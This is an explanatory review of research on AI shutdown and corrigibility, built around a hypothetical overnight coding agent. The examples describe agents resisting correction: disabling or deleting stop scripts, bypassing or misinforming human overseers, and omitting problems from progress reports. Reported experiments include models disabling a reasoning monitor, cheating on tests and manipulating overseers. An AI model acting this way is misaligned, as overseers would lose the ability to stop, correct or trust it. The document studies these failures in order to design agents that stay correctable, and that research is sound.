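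Let *e*₁ be the chance that the engineer stops a good switchover and *e*₂ the chance that the engineer lets a bad one through. With the agent 90 per cent confident, waiting is worth 9 × (1 − *e*₁) − 5*e*₂. The agent defers if

9*e*₁ + 5*e*₂ < 5.

An engineer who approves everything has an *e*₁ of 0 and an *e*₂ of 1, so the two sides are equal. The agent gains nothing from such an engineer, but it has no reason to disable the stop script either. An engineer who catches every bad switchover can also stop up to five in nine of the good ones before the agent would prefer to disable the script. This agent's incentive to resist comes from needless stops. By this reasoning, the Claude Code users who approved almost every permission request would not have provoked resistance.

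Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the human mostly errs when little is at stake. In their model, she lets an action go ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β at 10, she would approve the good switchover 73 per cent of the time and the disastrous one less than 1 per cent of the time. Waiting would then be worth about 6.5, compared with about 5.2 if she were wrong 27 per cent of the time in both cases.

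They also derived a formula for a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × Pr(*C*).

π′ measures how steeply her willingness to approve rises with *U*, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if her stops were random. The other term is what it gains because they depend on *U*. If the robot's best guess is 10 and the human makes no mistakes, Δ is 0.04 with a standard deviation of 5, 0.83 with a standard deviation of 10, and about 4 with a standard deviation of 20.

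An AI agent is sometimes right not to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no other passengers. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

Designers can't secure deference just by making a robot doubt everything. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot designed to be less certain than its evidence warranted, it had more incentive to wait. Past a certain point, though, it produced less value, because a robot that discounts what it knows is bad at choosing what to propose. The value fell faster when the robot had more actions to choose from. A coding agent chooses among a very large number of possible edits, so excessive doubt would be especially harmful to its performance.

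### An agent that learns as it works

The game lasts one round, but the coding agent works for hours and learns as it goes. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the game to many rounds so that the agent can accumulate information.

Suppose the agent checks samples of old invoices against the new database. Each check has an 80 per cent chance of passing if the switchover would be good and a 40 per cent chance if it would be bad. Each pass doubles the odds that the switchover is good.

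| Checks passed | Confidence that the switchover is good | Highest error rate at which the agent defers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 36% |
| 1 | 94.7% | 22% |
| 2 | 97.3% | 12% |
| 3 | 98.6% | 6.5% |
| 4 | 99.3% | 3.4% |

If the engineer is wrong one time in ten, the agent would obey a stop order after two checks but not after three, even though its goal and its opinion of the engineer haven't changed. Run length doesn't appear in the calculation, so a week of work that taught the agent nothing about the value of switching over would leave the limit at 36 per cent. But long autonomous runs usually produce evidence, so they can lead even an initially deferential agent to resist.

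Eliezer Yudkowsky, of MIRI, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. In his version, the agent protects itself before it becomes confident, because it foresees that it could learn what it needs.

Suppose the coding agent could read the finance team's messages and learn from them, with 99 per cent accuracy, whether to switch over. If it leaves the decision to an engineer who is wrong one time in ten, its expected payoff is 7.6. If it reads the messages first but leaves the stop script working, its expected payoff is about 8.0, because the engineer might still stop a good switchover. If it disables the script, reads the messages and decides for itself, its expected payoff is about 8.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed as a limitation that the human is the robot's only source of information in their game, and that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn and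 then decide. If the engineer were never wrong, the coding agent would do best by waiting, with an expected payoff of 9.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell about this. Russell replied that the robot would begin with broad beliefs and narrow them gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission as long as it had more to learn. He argued that it would also propose further observation to the human, rather than simply continue, unless it was certain that observing was harmless. Reading messages for an hour while the billing tables are locked might not be harmless. This answer works if the human is reliable but, as in the example above, can fail if she isn't.

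Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the related point that in ordinary decision problems, an agent that can't learn any more about its reward behaves exactly as if the average of the possible rewards were the true one. Uncertainty therefore supports deference only while the agent could still learn something from the human's decision.

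Russell and Yudkowsky disagree mainly over whether the agent could end up with wrong beliefs about human preferences that no evidence would correct. The article's example is an AI that wants to make paperclips in people's favourite colour. When people object, it asks which colour they like and carries on making paperclips. Russell objected that such an AI must have started out giving zero probability to every goal except paperclips. He added that an AI whose beliefs were only slightly wrong would probably still serve people much better than they could serve themselves. Yudkowsky thinks any learning rule people currently know how to write would settle on something far from what they value.

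A coding agent could make the paperclip mistake on a small scale. If it considers only that the company wants the migration by seven or by nine, a stop order can change which deadline it believes in, but no order will lead it to conclude that the company has cancelled the migration. Russell is right that a broader set of starting beliefs would prevent this. But people want an off switch partly because they might have built the agent with the wrong beliefs, and in that case the theorem offers no protection.

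Learning doesn't always make an agent less deferential. If the agent's fourth invoice check fails, its odds drop by a factor of three and it will again defer to an engineer who is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Even after hours of checking invoices, the agent will have learned little about whether auditors still need the old database, so it could be confident about switching over and very unsure about deleting the old copy. And an agent that knew exactly what the company wanted might still not know something the engineer does, such as that the finance team is in the middle of a billing run. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give this as a reason to keep an off switch even on a robot that knows the human's preferences perfectly.

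### Learning preferences from examples

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds to the original game an account of how the robot forms its beliefs. The human first sends the robot a message listing choices she has made, for instance between risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates her tastes from these choices and then decides whether to use a new recipe, leave the decision to her or do nothing. The original results still hold. The robot never has a reason to disable the switch if the human is reliable, but if she is fallible, it will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her tastes, and even then it may not.

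Benavoli and colleagues compared four ways of estimating a person's tastes in 1,000 simulations, each with randomly generated tastes and 30 choices containing some errors. The method that kept only its best estimate never deferred. The three that also tracked uncertainty sometimes deferred, and differed little from one another. The researchers conclude that developers shouldn't build such systems from models that give no measure of uncertainty, which they say include ordinary neural networks.

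The simulations can't support so strong a conclusion about today's agents. A robot with no doubts can't gain by consulting a fallible human, so the result follows from the theorem and would have been the same with any data. Neural network agents can also defer for reasons that the game doesn't include, as Claude does when it stops to ask a question.

Benavoli and colleagues also point out that a person's choices never fully reveal her utility, because they show which options she prefers but not by how much. This seems to leave the robot with some doubt that learning can't remove, but that doubt gives it little reason to defer. To know whether a reliable human would stop it, the robot needs to know only whether she prefers the new recipe to the old one, and her choices can reveal that.

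In both versions the human responds to something the robot has proposed, whereas the engineer gives the order at 4.40 unprompted. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) comes closer to the engineer's case by letting the human send an explicit shutdown command along with her preferences.

### When asking has a price

In the original game, the robot loses nothing by consulting the human. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if consulting her involves any loss, a robot that is certain of her preferences will always bypass her, even if she never makes a mistake. Without that loss, waiting is at best as good as acting for such a robot, so any loss makes waiting worse. An uncertain robot will accept some loss. With a faultless engineer, the coding agent would accept a loss of up to 5 to ask when it is 90 per cent confident, but only up to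 0.5 when it is 99 per cent confident.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) separates the cost of asking from the cost to the human of investigating. Suppose asking costs 0.3, a proper check costs 2, and the engineer checks only when there is a problem. If the agent is 90 per cent confident, it gains 0.1 × (50 − 2) − 0.3 = 4.5 by asking. At 99 per cent it gains 0.18, and at 99.5 per cent it would lose 0.06, so it stops asking.

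If an agent working overnight asks permission, it wakes the engineer and loses time before the seven o'clock deadline while it waits for an answer. A working stop script doesn't disrupt anything until someone uses it. An agent could therefore sensibly stop asking about routine steps and still have good reason not to touch the script. Most people would want an autonomous agent to behave this way, but the original game can't represent such an agent, because its robot either waits for the human or bypasses her.

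*The Oversight Game* (2025) models a series of decisions in which the agent learns when to ask and when to act alone. The agent defers because of the rewards it has learned from, not because it doubts what the human wants.

### When the agent knows things the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant to her decision, but after working alone for six hours and forty minutes, the coding agent knows a good deal that the engineer doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that a robot with information the human lacks may have an incentive to bypass her, even if she is perfectly rational and they share the same interests.

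In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. An AI assistant has code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
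| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from its request. On version 1.0 she faces an even chance of +3 or −5, so she refuses. On version 2.0 she faces an even chance of −1 or +5, so she agrees. The average result over the four combinations is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The assistant can do better by asking only about modern code and running legacy code without asking. Running the legacy code yields +3 or −1. When the assistant asks, the user can infer that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the best the pair can do. The assistant bypasses her half the time, although both want the same thing and neither makes a mistake.

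Telling the human more doesn't necessarily make the assistant more deferential. Garber and colleagues describe a variant with three equally likely versions and two kinds of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of her version number, the assistant does best by always asking, which gives an average payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, always asking gives 7/6, but the assistant can get 4/3 by running code A without asking and asking only about code B. She then knows that any request is about code B, so she can refuse it in just the case where it would crash her computer. The extra information helps them both, but they can make full use of it only if the assistant asks less often.

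Garber and colleagues also found conditions under which deference is safe. Always asking is an optimal policy if the assistant knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. But a partial report may not be enough. They constructed cases in which allowing the assistant one additional message changes its best policy from always asking to almost never asking. They also found that if the human infers nothing from the assistant's decision to ask, giving her better information can make the result worse, so the assistant might gain by keeping her less informed.

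The assistant bypasses the user only when that is better for both of them on average, but Garber and colleagues caution that the numbers behind this may not include everything the human cares about. If version 2.0 users hated having strange code run on their machines, −1 would be the wrong value and the assistant's policy would be wrong too. For the coding agent, the practical remedy is to keep the engineer informed. The longer it works alone, the more it has to report, and an engineer who wakes at 4.40 can't take in six hours of work at once.

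### Listening to the human and overruling her

The philosopher Sven Neth (2025) doubts that uncertainty can guarantee deference. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* builds on an example of Russell's in which an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. In Russell's version, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. On average, booking without asking is worth 10 and asking is worth 18. Neth makes Rob more confident by changing the range to −10 to 90, which raises the averages to 40 for booking without asking and 40.5 for asking.

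If Alice's answer misrepresents what she wants with probability *e*, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*e*. Rob would do better to book without asking once *e* is above about 1.2 per cent, compared with about 31 per cent in Russell's version. Rob might mishear Alice, or she might be lying or deceiving herself about what she wants. Neth doesn't think designers can solve this by making Rob ignore these possibilities, because an assistant with such a poor understanding of people would be bad at many other tasks.

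The example also shows that deferring differs from listening. By the theorem about free information, Rob should never mind hearing Alice's answer. But deferring means doing what she says, so Rob can't hear her out and then book anyway. If her answers are wrong 2 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 39.7, while listening and then deciding is worth 40, because Rob would book whatever she said. An agent like this could read the engineer's order at 4.40, take it seriously as evidence and still carry on.

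Neth adds that some agents might not want the information. The theorem about free information assumes that an agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. An agent that doubts it will revise its beliefs correctly can also have reason to refuse evidence. Revising beliefs exactly is too hard to compute in general, so a capable agent would probably have some doubt about doing it correctly.

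Neth accepts that an agent with well-founded beliefs is right not to defer to an unreliable person, but points out that the outcome then depends on the agent's initial beliefs. The game was attractive because it seemed to free designers from having to specify human preferences correctly. If the human can be wrong, designers must instead correctly specify the agent's initial beliefs about those preferences, which may be just as hard.

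Getting them wrong can do serious harm. Suppose the coding agent is 99 per cent confident in the switchover when the evidence justifies only 50 per cent, and the engineer is wrong one time in ten. The agent calculates that acting is worth 9.4 and waiting about 8.9, so it acts. On the evidence, acting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 50 = −20 and waiting is worth 2. The agent's overconfidence leads it both to make the wrong choice and to ignore the person who could have corrected it. *The Veto Variable* cites a similar result by Carey, that an agent with mistaken beliefs about a person's values or rationality can resist correction even in a framework meant to prevent such resistance.

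Neth's 1.2 per cent limit makes the problem look worse than it is in that example. If Rob's beliefs are accurate, he loses at most half a point by booking without asking. The objection has more force when an action is irreversible. Neth borrows another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. An agent that is nearly certain people would accept this might go ahead without asking. Even an agent that defers in almost every case would do great harm if this were one of the exceptions.

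### The goal the game takes for granted

In all these versions, the robot aims to serve the human. Hudson points out that giving an AI that aim is itself a difficult open problem. A coding agent that wants only a finished migration might be very unsure whether its code works, whether the server will hold up and whether it will finish by seven. These doubts don't give it the incentive in the theorem, because they aren't about whether anyone wants the migration. The agent could still use the engineer's technical advice, but an order to abandon the job would give it no information it cared about.

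Developers also don't know how to write the required uncertainty into a neural network. Yudkowsky argued in the 2022 exchange that current training methods offer no way to point a system at something like "what this person wants" and be sure that it has learned that. Russell replied that this is a limitation of deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people can program directly. Today's coding agents run on deep learning, so the theorem describes an incentive that their developers would like to create but doesn't show how to create it.

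## Designs for agents that work alone and still stop

The off-switch game does not help with a coding agent whose only goal is to finish the migration. If autonomy and corrigibility are separate properties, some design should let even that agent work alone all night and still stop when the engineer tells it to. The four designs below each change a different part of how an agent chooses or learns.

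### Compensating the agent for a stop

At 4.40 the coding agent expects 0.95 from carrying on and 0.10 from stopping. Utility indifference, an idea of Stuart Armstrong's that Soares and colleagues examined in *Corrigibility*, adds the missing 0.85 to the agent's utility whenever someone stops it. If the chance of a stop is *p*, the agent now expects

(1 − *p*) × 0.95 + *p* × (0.10 + 0.85) = 0.95.

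The result is the same for every value of *p*, so the agent gains nothing by changing the chance of a stop.

The compensation has to be exact. At 0.80, the agent would still gain 0.05 by averting the stop, and at 0.90 it would gain 0.05 by provoking one. The right amount also changes during the night, so the formula has to recalculate it from the agent's own expectations.

An agent that doesn't care whether anyone stops it has no reason to look after its off switch. Suppose the coding agent notices that its stop script has failed, and that repairing it would use up working time worth 0.001. A working script changes only *p*, so the agent leaves it broken, although a corrigible agent would repair it or tell someone. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) makes a similar point about removing the switch. If removing the switch would leave the agent slightly worse off, the agent leaves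 it alone. But if the parts or computing power would be useful for something else, the agent gains by taking the switch apart. The coding agent would delete its stop script to free some memory. It would also have no objection to starting a second agent without one.

Compensation distorts the agent's planning too. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, points out that agents of this kind behave as if they were certain that nobody will shut them down. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the company will need the server at five and stop the migration. The agent can convert the data in batches, which is worth 0.95 if it finishes and 0.60 if someone stops it, or all at once, which is worth 0.97 if it finishes and nothing if someone stops it. Converting in batches is worth 0.635 on average, and converting all at once is worth 0.097. The compensated agent compares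 only the values for finishing, 0.95 and 0.97, so it converts everything at once.

Soares and colleagues found a further problem, which they called managing the news. The compensated agent counts only the utility it expects if nobody stops it, so it gains by arranging to be stopped on nights when the migration would fail. Suppose a check at midnight is equally likely to find the old records clean or damaged, and the migration will succeed only if they are clean. Before the check, the agent could set the stop script to run automatically if the check finds damage. The migration would then succeed every night the agent wasn't stopped, so the agent's expected utility would rise from 0.5 to 1, although no more migrations would succeed than before.

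Thornley notes that the proposals specify this utility function but include no method of training an agent to have it.

### Learning as if nobody ever interrupted

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong introduced safe interruptibility in 2016 for agents that learn by trial and error while people interrupt them. Such an agent might learn from the interruptions themselves and start avoiding whatever tends to cause them.

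Suppose an agent trains on two kinds of job, converting billing tables for a reward of 10 and converting customer tables for a reward of 8. In half of the billing jobs, a supervisor steps in just after the agent opens the tables and makes it wait, which earns no reward. What the agent learns about opening billing tables depends on how it updates its estimates.

After an action that earns reward *r* and leads to a new state *s*′, Q-learning moves *Q*, its estimate of that action's value in the old state, towards

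*r* + γ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where the maximum is over all the actions *a*′ available in the new state and γ is the discount factor. Once the billing tables are open, the best available action is to convert them, so opening them is worth 10 (ignoring discounting). It makes no difference that the supervisor often forced the agent to wait, because the formula uses the best next action and not the one that happened.

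Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the action that actually came next:

*r* + γ × *Q*(*s*′, *a*′).

Half the time that action was waiting, so Sarsa values opening the billing tables at about 5 and learns to prefer customer tables. Replacing the forced action in the formula with the one the agent would have chosen fixes this, and the modified Sarsa also values opening the billing tables at 10. Both methods still need the supervisor to let some billing jobs finish, or the agent would never learn their value.

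*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) lists safe interruptibility as one of only three shutdown proposals that researchers have tested experimentally. Even when it works, if the supervisor keeps stepping in after training, the agent keeps choosing billing tables and averages 5 when it could have had 8. The agent also learns nothing from the supervisor's reasons. If people keep stopping it because it corrupts invoices, it will go back to the invoices unless its reward also reflects the damage.

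The result covers interruptions that replace one of the agent's actions and change nothing else. Hudson notes that the result requires a description of the world that leaves out both the agent and its shutdown signals. Suppose the description includes a file whose presence ends the run for good. Once the file exists, no action earns any reward, so even the best action is worth zero. Q-learning then values states without the file more highly, and if one of the agent's actions deletes the file, the agent learns to take that action.

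An agent that plans can anticipate an interruption without having experienced one in training. The coding agent can read the stop script at ten in the evening and work out that it would end the migration. Its plan then accounts for the script as it would any other cause of failure, regardless of how its training treated interruptions.

### A preference about stopping is enough

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) describes an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause a press. In the overnight case, the chance of a press might be 4 per cent if the agent leaves the button alone, 1 per cent if it interferes and 50 per cent if it provokes the engineer. Thornley proved that an agent that prefers to keep running will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers to shut down will reliably try to cause it.

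The theorem has six conditions, most of which are hard to object to. For example, the agent thinks at least one step ahead, its preferences aren't circular, and if it prefers one outcome to another, it also prefers a higher chance of that outcome. The most disputable condition is that the agent doesn't mind tampering in itself. This first theorem also assumes that the agent gives nothing up by tampering.

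An agent could avoid the incentive to influence the button by having no preference between stopping and continuing, but a second theorem shows why that is difficult. Suppose an agent gathers facts and can find zero to five of them in either a short or a long run, which makes 36 pairs of one short and one long run. Suppose also that its preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or ranks them equal. If it ranks three facts in a short run equal to three in a long run, it must prefer four in a long run to three in a short one. It can therefore lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs, and in the rest it has a reason to influence the button.

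Making an agent give something up in order to tamper doesn't solve the problem either, because a patient agent will accept the loss. Suppose the agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and thinks that shutting down after the first step is no worse than carrying on and finding nothing. It will then give up all 50 facts at the first step to prevent a shutdown and find 101 at the second.

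Developers could try to train the agent to dislike tampering. Thornley objects that nobody could tell whether the dislike was general or strong enough. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still talk the engineer out of pressing it, build a decoy or get another agent to interfere. And a dislike strong enough to prevent tampering in training might not prevent it when the agent found an unusually good opportunity.

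### What a request changes

Thorstad replies that the theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk than leave it, but prefers to drop it when told to. A request to shut down can change an agent's preference in two ways. It is evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, which is how uncertainty produces deference in the off-switch game. It also makes carrying on an act of disobedience, which an agent that cares about people's wishes may object to even if it may not otherwise mind working through the night.

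Carey and Everitt model shutdown with two decisions by the agent. The agent makes the first before the human responds, and it can affect whether she asks for a shutdown. The second comes after she responds and is about whether to comply. Thorstad's reply is persuasive about the second decision. If the engineer asks a coding agent to stop at 4.40, and the agent gives enough weight to the engineer's wishes, it has a reason to stop that it didn't have at 4.39.

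The reply applies less well to the earlier decision, because at midnight nobody has asked the agent for anything. An agent that would obey any request might still leave problems out of its progress report to avoid getting one. Thorstad is also concerned with shutdown requests that warn of a catastrophe, which would give an agent much more information than an unexplained order to stop moving billing records.

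### No preference about how long to run

Thornley proposes training agents whose preferences are incomplete. He calls everything that happens in a run a trajectory, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent should have many preferences between trajectories of the same length and none between trajectories of different lengths. "Preference" here describes behaviour, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it would choose between them at random.

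Under Thornley's proposal, the agent prefers two coins to one within long runs, but no number of coins makes it prefer a long run to a short one. If it instead ranked a short run and a long one as equal, one more coin in the long run would make it prefer the long run. Thornley's agent has incomplete preferences, so the argument about the 36 pairs doesn't apply to it.

Thornley acknowledges that an agent that chose at random between obeying and resisting would be of little use. He answers that a competent agent in the real world never faces a choice between two run lengths that are both certain. Whatever it does, it should allow for some chance of an early stop and some chance of a late one. He then proves, given further conditions that he expects competent agents to meet, that the agent will never give up anything to shift probability from one length to another. He compares it to a customer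 who gets a free ice cream, with the flavour decided by spinning a wheel. If she has no preference between any of the flavours, she won't bribe the server to bias the wheel.

In one of his examples, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow a shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort resisting it:

| | Chance of an early stop | Paperclips if stopped early | Paperclips if stopped late | Average |
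|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised its average number of paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent instead compares its options separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip than resisting would, whether the shutdown comes early or late, so it allows shutdown.

Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes, which says that you will either go to jail or not, and either way you would be richer if you hadn't paid. The argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley considers a similar case, about paying a shady character to protect a parked car. He replies that dominance reasoning fails there because the owner prefers paying and having an intact windscreen to not paying and having a broken one, whereas his agent has no corresponding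 preference for a longer run. This is a good answer to the charge that the agent is confused, but it doesn't settle whether people would want such an agent working for them.

The proof requires that resisting leave the agent worse off at some length and better off at none. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, since resistance uses time and computing power that could go into the agent's work. One exception is accidental resistance. His paperclip agent might build a factory on top of its shutdown button because that was the most convenient site, so he recommends having several ways to shut an agent down, which it is unlikely to block all at once by chance. The proof covers only attempts to influence whether a stop signal arrives. Developers would still have to make sure that the agent shuts down when it receives one, and a coding agent can ignore a message and carry on with no extra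 effort.

Such an agent can still work towards distant results. Thornley extends the proof to show that, under some further conditions, the agent adds up the utility it expects at each possible run length and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose its run may be short or long, and it can earn a user either $1 now or $3 later if it is still running. Earning the money now gives $1 at both lengths, for a total of 2. Waiting gives nothing at the short length and $3 at the long one, for a total of 3, so the agent waits. It behaves much like a person who is certain that nothing they do can change when they will die, and who therefore still makes investments but spends nothing on staying alive.

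### Training an agent to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, devised a training reward for producing these preferences. An agent plays the same small game many times over, with no memory of earlier rounds. In round *i*, it receives this reward for collecting a coin of value *c*:

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here *k* is the number of run lengths available, *a* is how often the agent has already chosen its current length, *m* is the most it could have collected at that length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Dividing by *m* makes the best result on a short run worth as much as the best result on a long one. The λ term reduces the reward for lengths the agent has chosen too often.

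Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two possible run lengths, and the agent has chosen the long run in each of the first four rounds. In the fifth, the best result on another long run earns it 0.81, and the best result on a short run earns 1.23. Alternating would work well, but the agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it does best by picking a length at random each time and then collecting as much as that length allows. Thornley and colleagues proved that every policy that maximises this reward works this way.

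The earlier test of the reward used a single gridworld. Cullen and colleagues extended it to 200 layouts that the agents had not seen in training, none larger than five squares by five. Each layout contains coins and a button that delays shutdown. They also gave a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, written versions of the puzzle with five possible answers. "Usefulness" is the share of coins an agent collects out of those available in a run of the length it ended up with. "Neutrality" measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the run lengths, and ranges from 0 to 1 when there are two lengths.

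| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, new reward | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld agent trained with PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Gridworld agent trained with A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.97 |

PPO and A2C are standard training algorithms. The new reward made the gridworld agents better at collecting coins in unfamiliar layouts, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. Agents with the ordinary reward did better on the training layouts, so the researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the agents with the new reward from memorising those layouts. The gridworld agents' neutrality is less impressive than it may look, because an agent that chose one of two lengths 79 per cent of the time would still score about 0.75.

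Cullen and colleagues also gave the language models 100 scenarios in which they could get a higher reward by influencing a human overseer, which would reduce human oversight. The model with the ordinary reward did so 91 per cent of the time, and the one with the new reward 47 per cent. That is a large reduction, but 47 per cent is close to the coin toss that Thornley says would be a bad result. He predicts that an agent will stop choosing at random once it has learned to think in probabilities and resistance has a downside. Cullen and colleagues plan to test his prediction by putting agents trained in this way in uncertain environments.

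### What neutrality costs

The usefulness score does not capture a loss that Thorstad identifies. Suppose a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 3. A neutral agent that chooses each half the time averages 2, while an ordinary agent presses the delay button and gets 3 every time. Both have perfect usefulness scores because each collects every coin available in the runs it chooses. If the long run yielded 99 coins, the neutral agent would average 50. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

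Thornley's account of agents in uncertain environments removes the coin toss, but the agent still loses out. If pressing the delay button takes any effort, an agent that never makes an effort to change its run length won't press it, and it will usually end up with 1 coin. How much this matters depends on who decides how long the agent runs. If the company sets the coding agent's hours, the agent loses little by not wanting to extend them. Thornley also limits the damage by defining shutdown as receiving a particular signal. A collision then doesn't count as a shutdown, so a robot can still take care not to step in front of a car.

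Neutral agents can also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 honestly or steal $2, and it earns a further $100 if it is still running afterwards. The chance that it will still be running is 99 per cent after honest work and 1 per cent after theft. On average, honest work brings in about $100 and theft about $3. But the neutral agent steals, because theft brings in a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down. Neutrality keeps the agent from resisting shutdown, but it also means that the threat of shutdown doesn't deter the agent from stealing.

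Thornley replies that people can shut this agent down and retrain it to care about not stealing. They can keep correcting such mistakes because the agent never resists correction. This is an advantage over an agent that has to be right the first time, but retraining doesn't undo a theft, and some mistakes are harder to reverse than a theft.

The problem of managing the news arises here too. In Thornley's example, a coin toss will decide whether an agent could earn an extra $3 late in its run. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will fight off shutdown if the extra $3 becomes available. Building the robot raises the agent's expected earnings given a late stop from $2.50 to $3.33 and leaves its expected earnings given an early stop at $2, so the agent builds it. Thornley thinks such cases will be rare. The agent has to commit itself before the toss, because afterward it would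 again have no reason to spend anything on resistance.

### Hudson's free refusal

Hudson objects that Thornley's approach can reduce performance and still doesn't guarantee corrigibility, because the agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as certain. Suppose the stop script will end the coding agent's run at 4.41 unless it fails, which happens one time in ten thousand. In its last minute, the agent can write a handover note, worth 0.2 if the script works, or convert more files, worth 0.3 if the script fails. The note is the better choice, but an agent that gives both run lengths equal weight compares 0.2 with 0.3 and converts more files. Thornley lets developers choose the weights, but an agent that ignores how likely each length is won't adjust them when a shutdown command arrives.

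Hudson's own proposal, the corrigibility transformation, starts with an ordinary goal and changes how it rewards the agent:

1. The agent can refuse any stop order or other update that arrives through a designated channel, at no cost.
2. Its reward for an action is what the original goal would lead it to expect from that action if it refused all updates, whether or not it actually refuses them.
3. It receives a small bonus for accepting updates.
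4. It receives the reward as soon as it chooses the action, and it cares about nothing after that.

Suppose the coding agent can disable the stop script for 0.001, the chance of a stop order is 4 per cent, and the bonus is 0.01.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Work, refuse any stop | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Work, accept any stop | 0.916 | 0.960 |
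| Disable the script, then work, refuse any stop | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| Disable the script, then work, accept any stop | 0.949 | 0.959 |

Under the original goal, the agent refuses to stop, and if it couldn't refuse, it would disable the script. After the transformation, the agent can refuse freely, so disabling the script would waste effort, and the bonus makes accepting an order to stop better than refusing it. The agent gets the bonus for being willing to accept an order even if none arrives, so it has no reason to provoke one.

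Hudson proved that this transformation works for any goal that doesn't place value on the agent keeping that goal. If the effects of an action don't depend on which goal the agent has, the transformed agent performs as well as one with the original goal until somebody sends an update. No other corrigible goal does better by the standard of the original one. The agent will also let someone interrupt it halfway through an action.

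The agent cares only about its immediate reward, but it still takes long-term results into account because that reward is an estimate of what each action will lead to over the whole task. In practice, a trained part of the network has to supply this estimate. On a job unlike any in training, the estimate could be badly wrong, and the agent would then work badly even if it stopped on request.

Like utility indifference, the transformation works only if tampering hinders the agent's task. If deleting the stop script freed enough memory to make the agent more likely to finish, the agent would delete it. Hudson recommends setting up update channels so that disrupting them always hinders the task at least a little. He also extends the transformation to agents that create other agents, by penalising them for creating any that would resist updates. That version assumes that developers already know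 which actions would create such agents, and Hudson leaves a full definition for later work.

One of his experiments uses a gridworld where two kinds of square can halt the agent, one authorised and one unauthorised. The agent should disable only the unauthorised kind. The transformed agent usually did this, but agents with ordinary training almost never did, and neither did agents that received extra reward for updates or were forced to accept authorised ones.

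Hudson also gave three language models coding problems that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. A second model monitored their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. The models disabled the monitor 73 per cent of the time when the prompt told them to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable it, but only 1 per cent of the time when the prompt described the transformed version of the goal instead. They still cheated in about nine cases out of ten, as expected, because the transformation leaves the original goal alone and removes only the reason to avoid being shut down. But Hudson described the goal in a prompt and didn't train it into the models, so the result may mostly show that the models follow instructions about monitors.

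### Which premise each design removes

Each design breaks the argument for resistance at a different premise, and each suits different work.

| Design | Premise it removes | Long-running work it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | A stop lowers what the agent expects to achieve | Jobs that people seldom cut short |
| Safe interruptibility | The agent knows it can change the chance of a stop | Repetitive work learned by trial and error |
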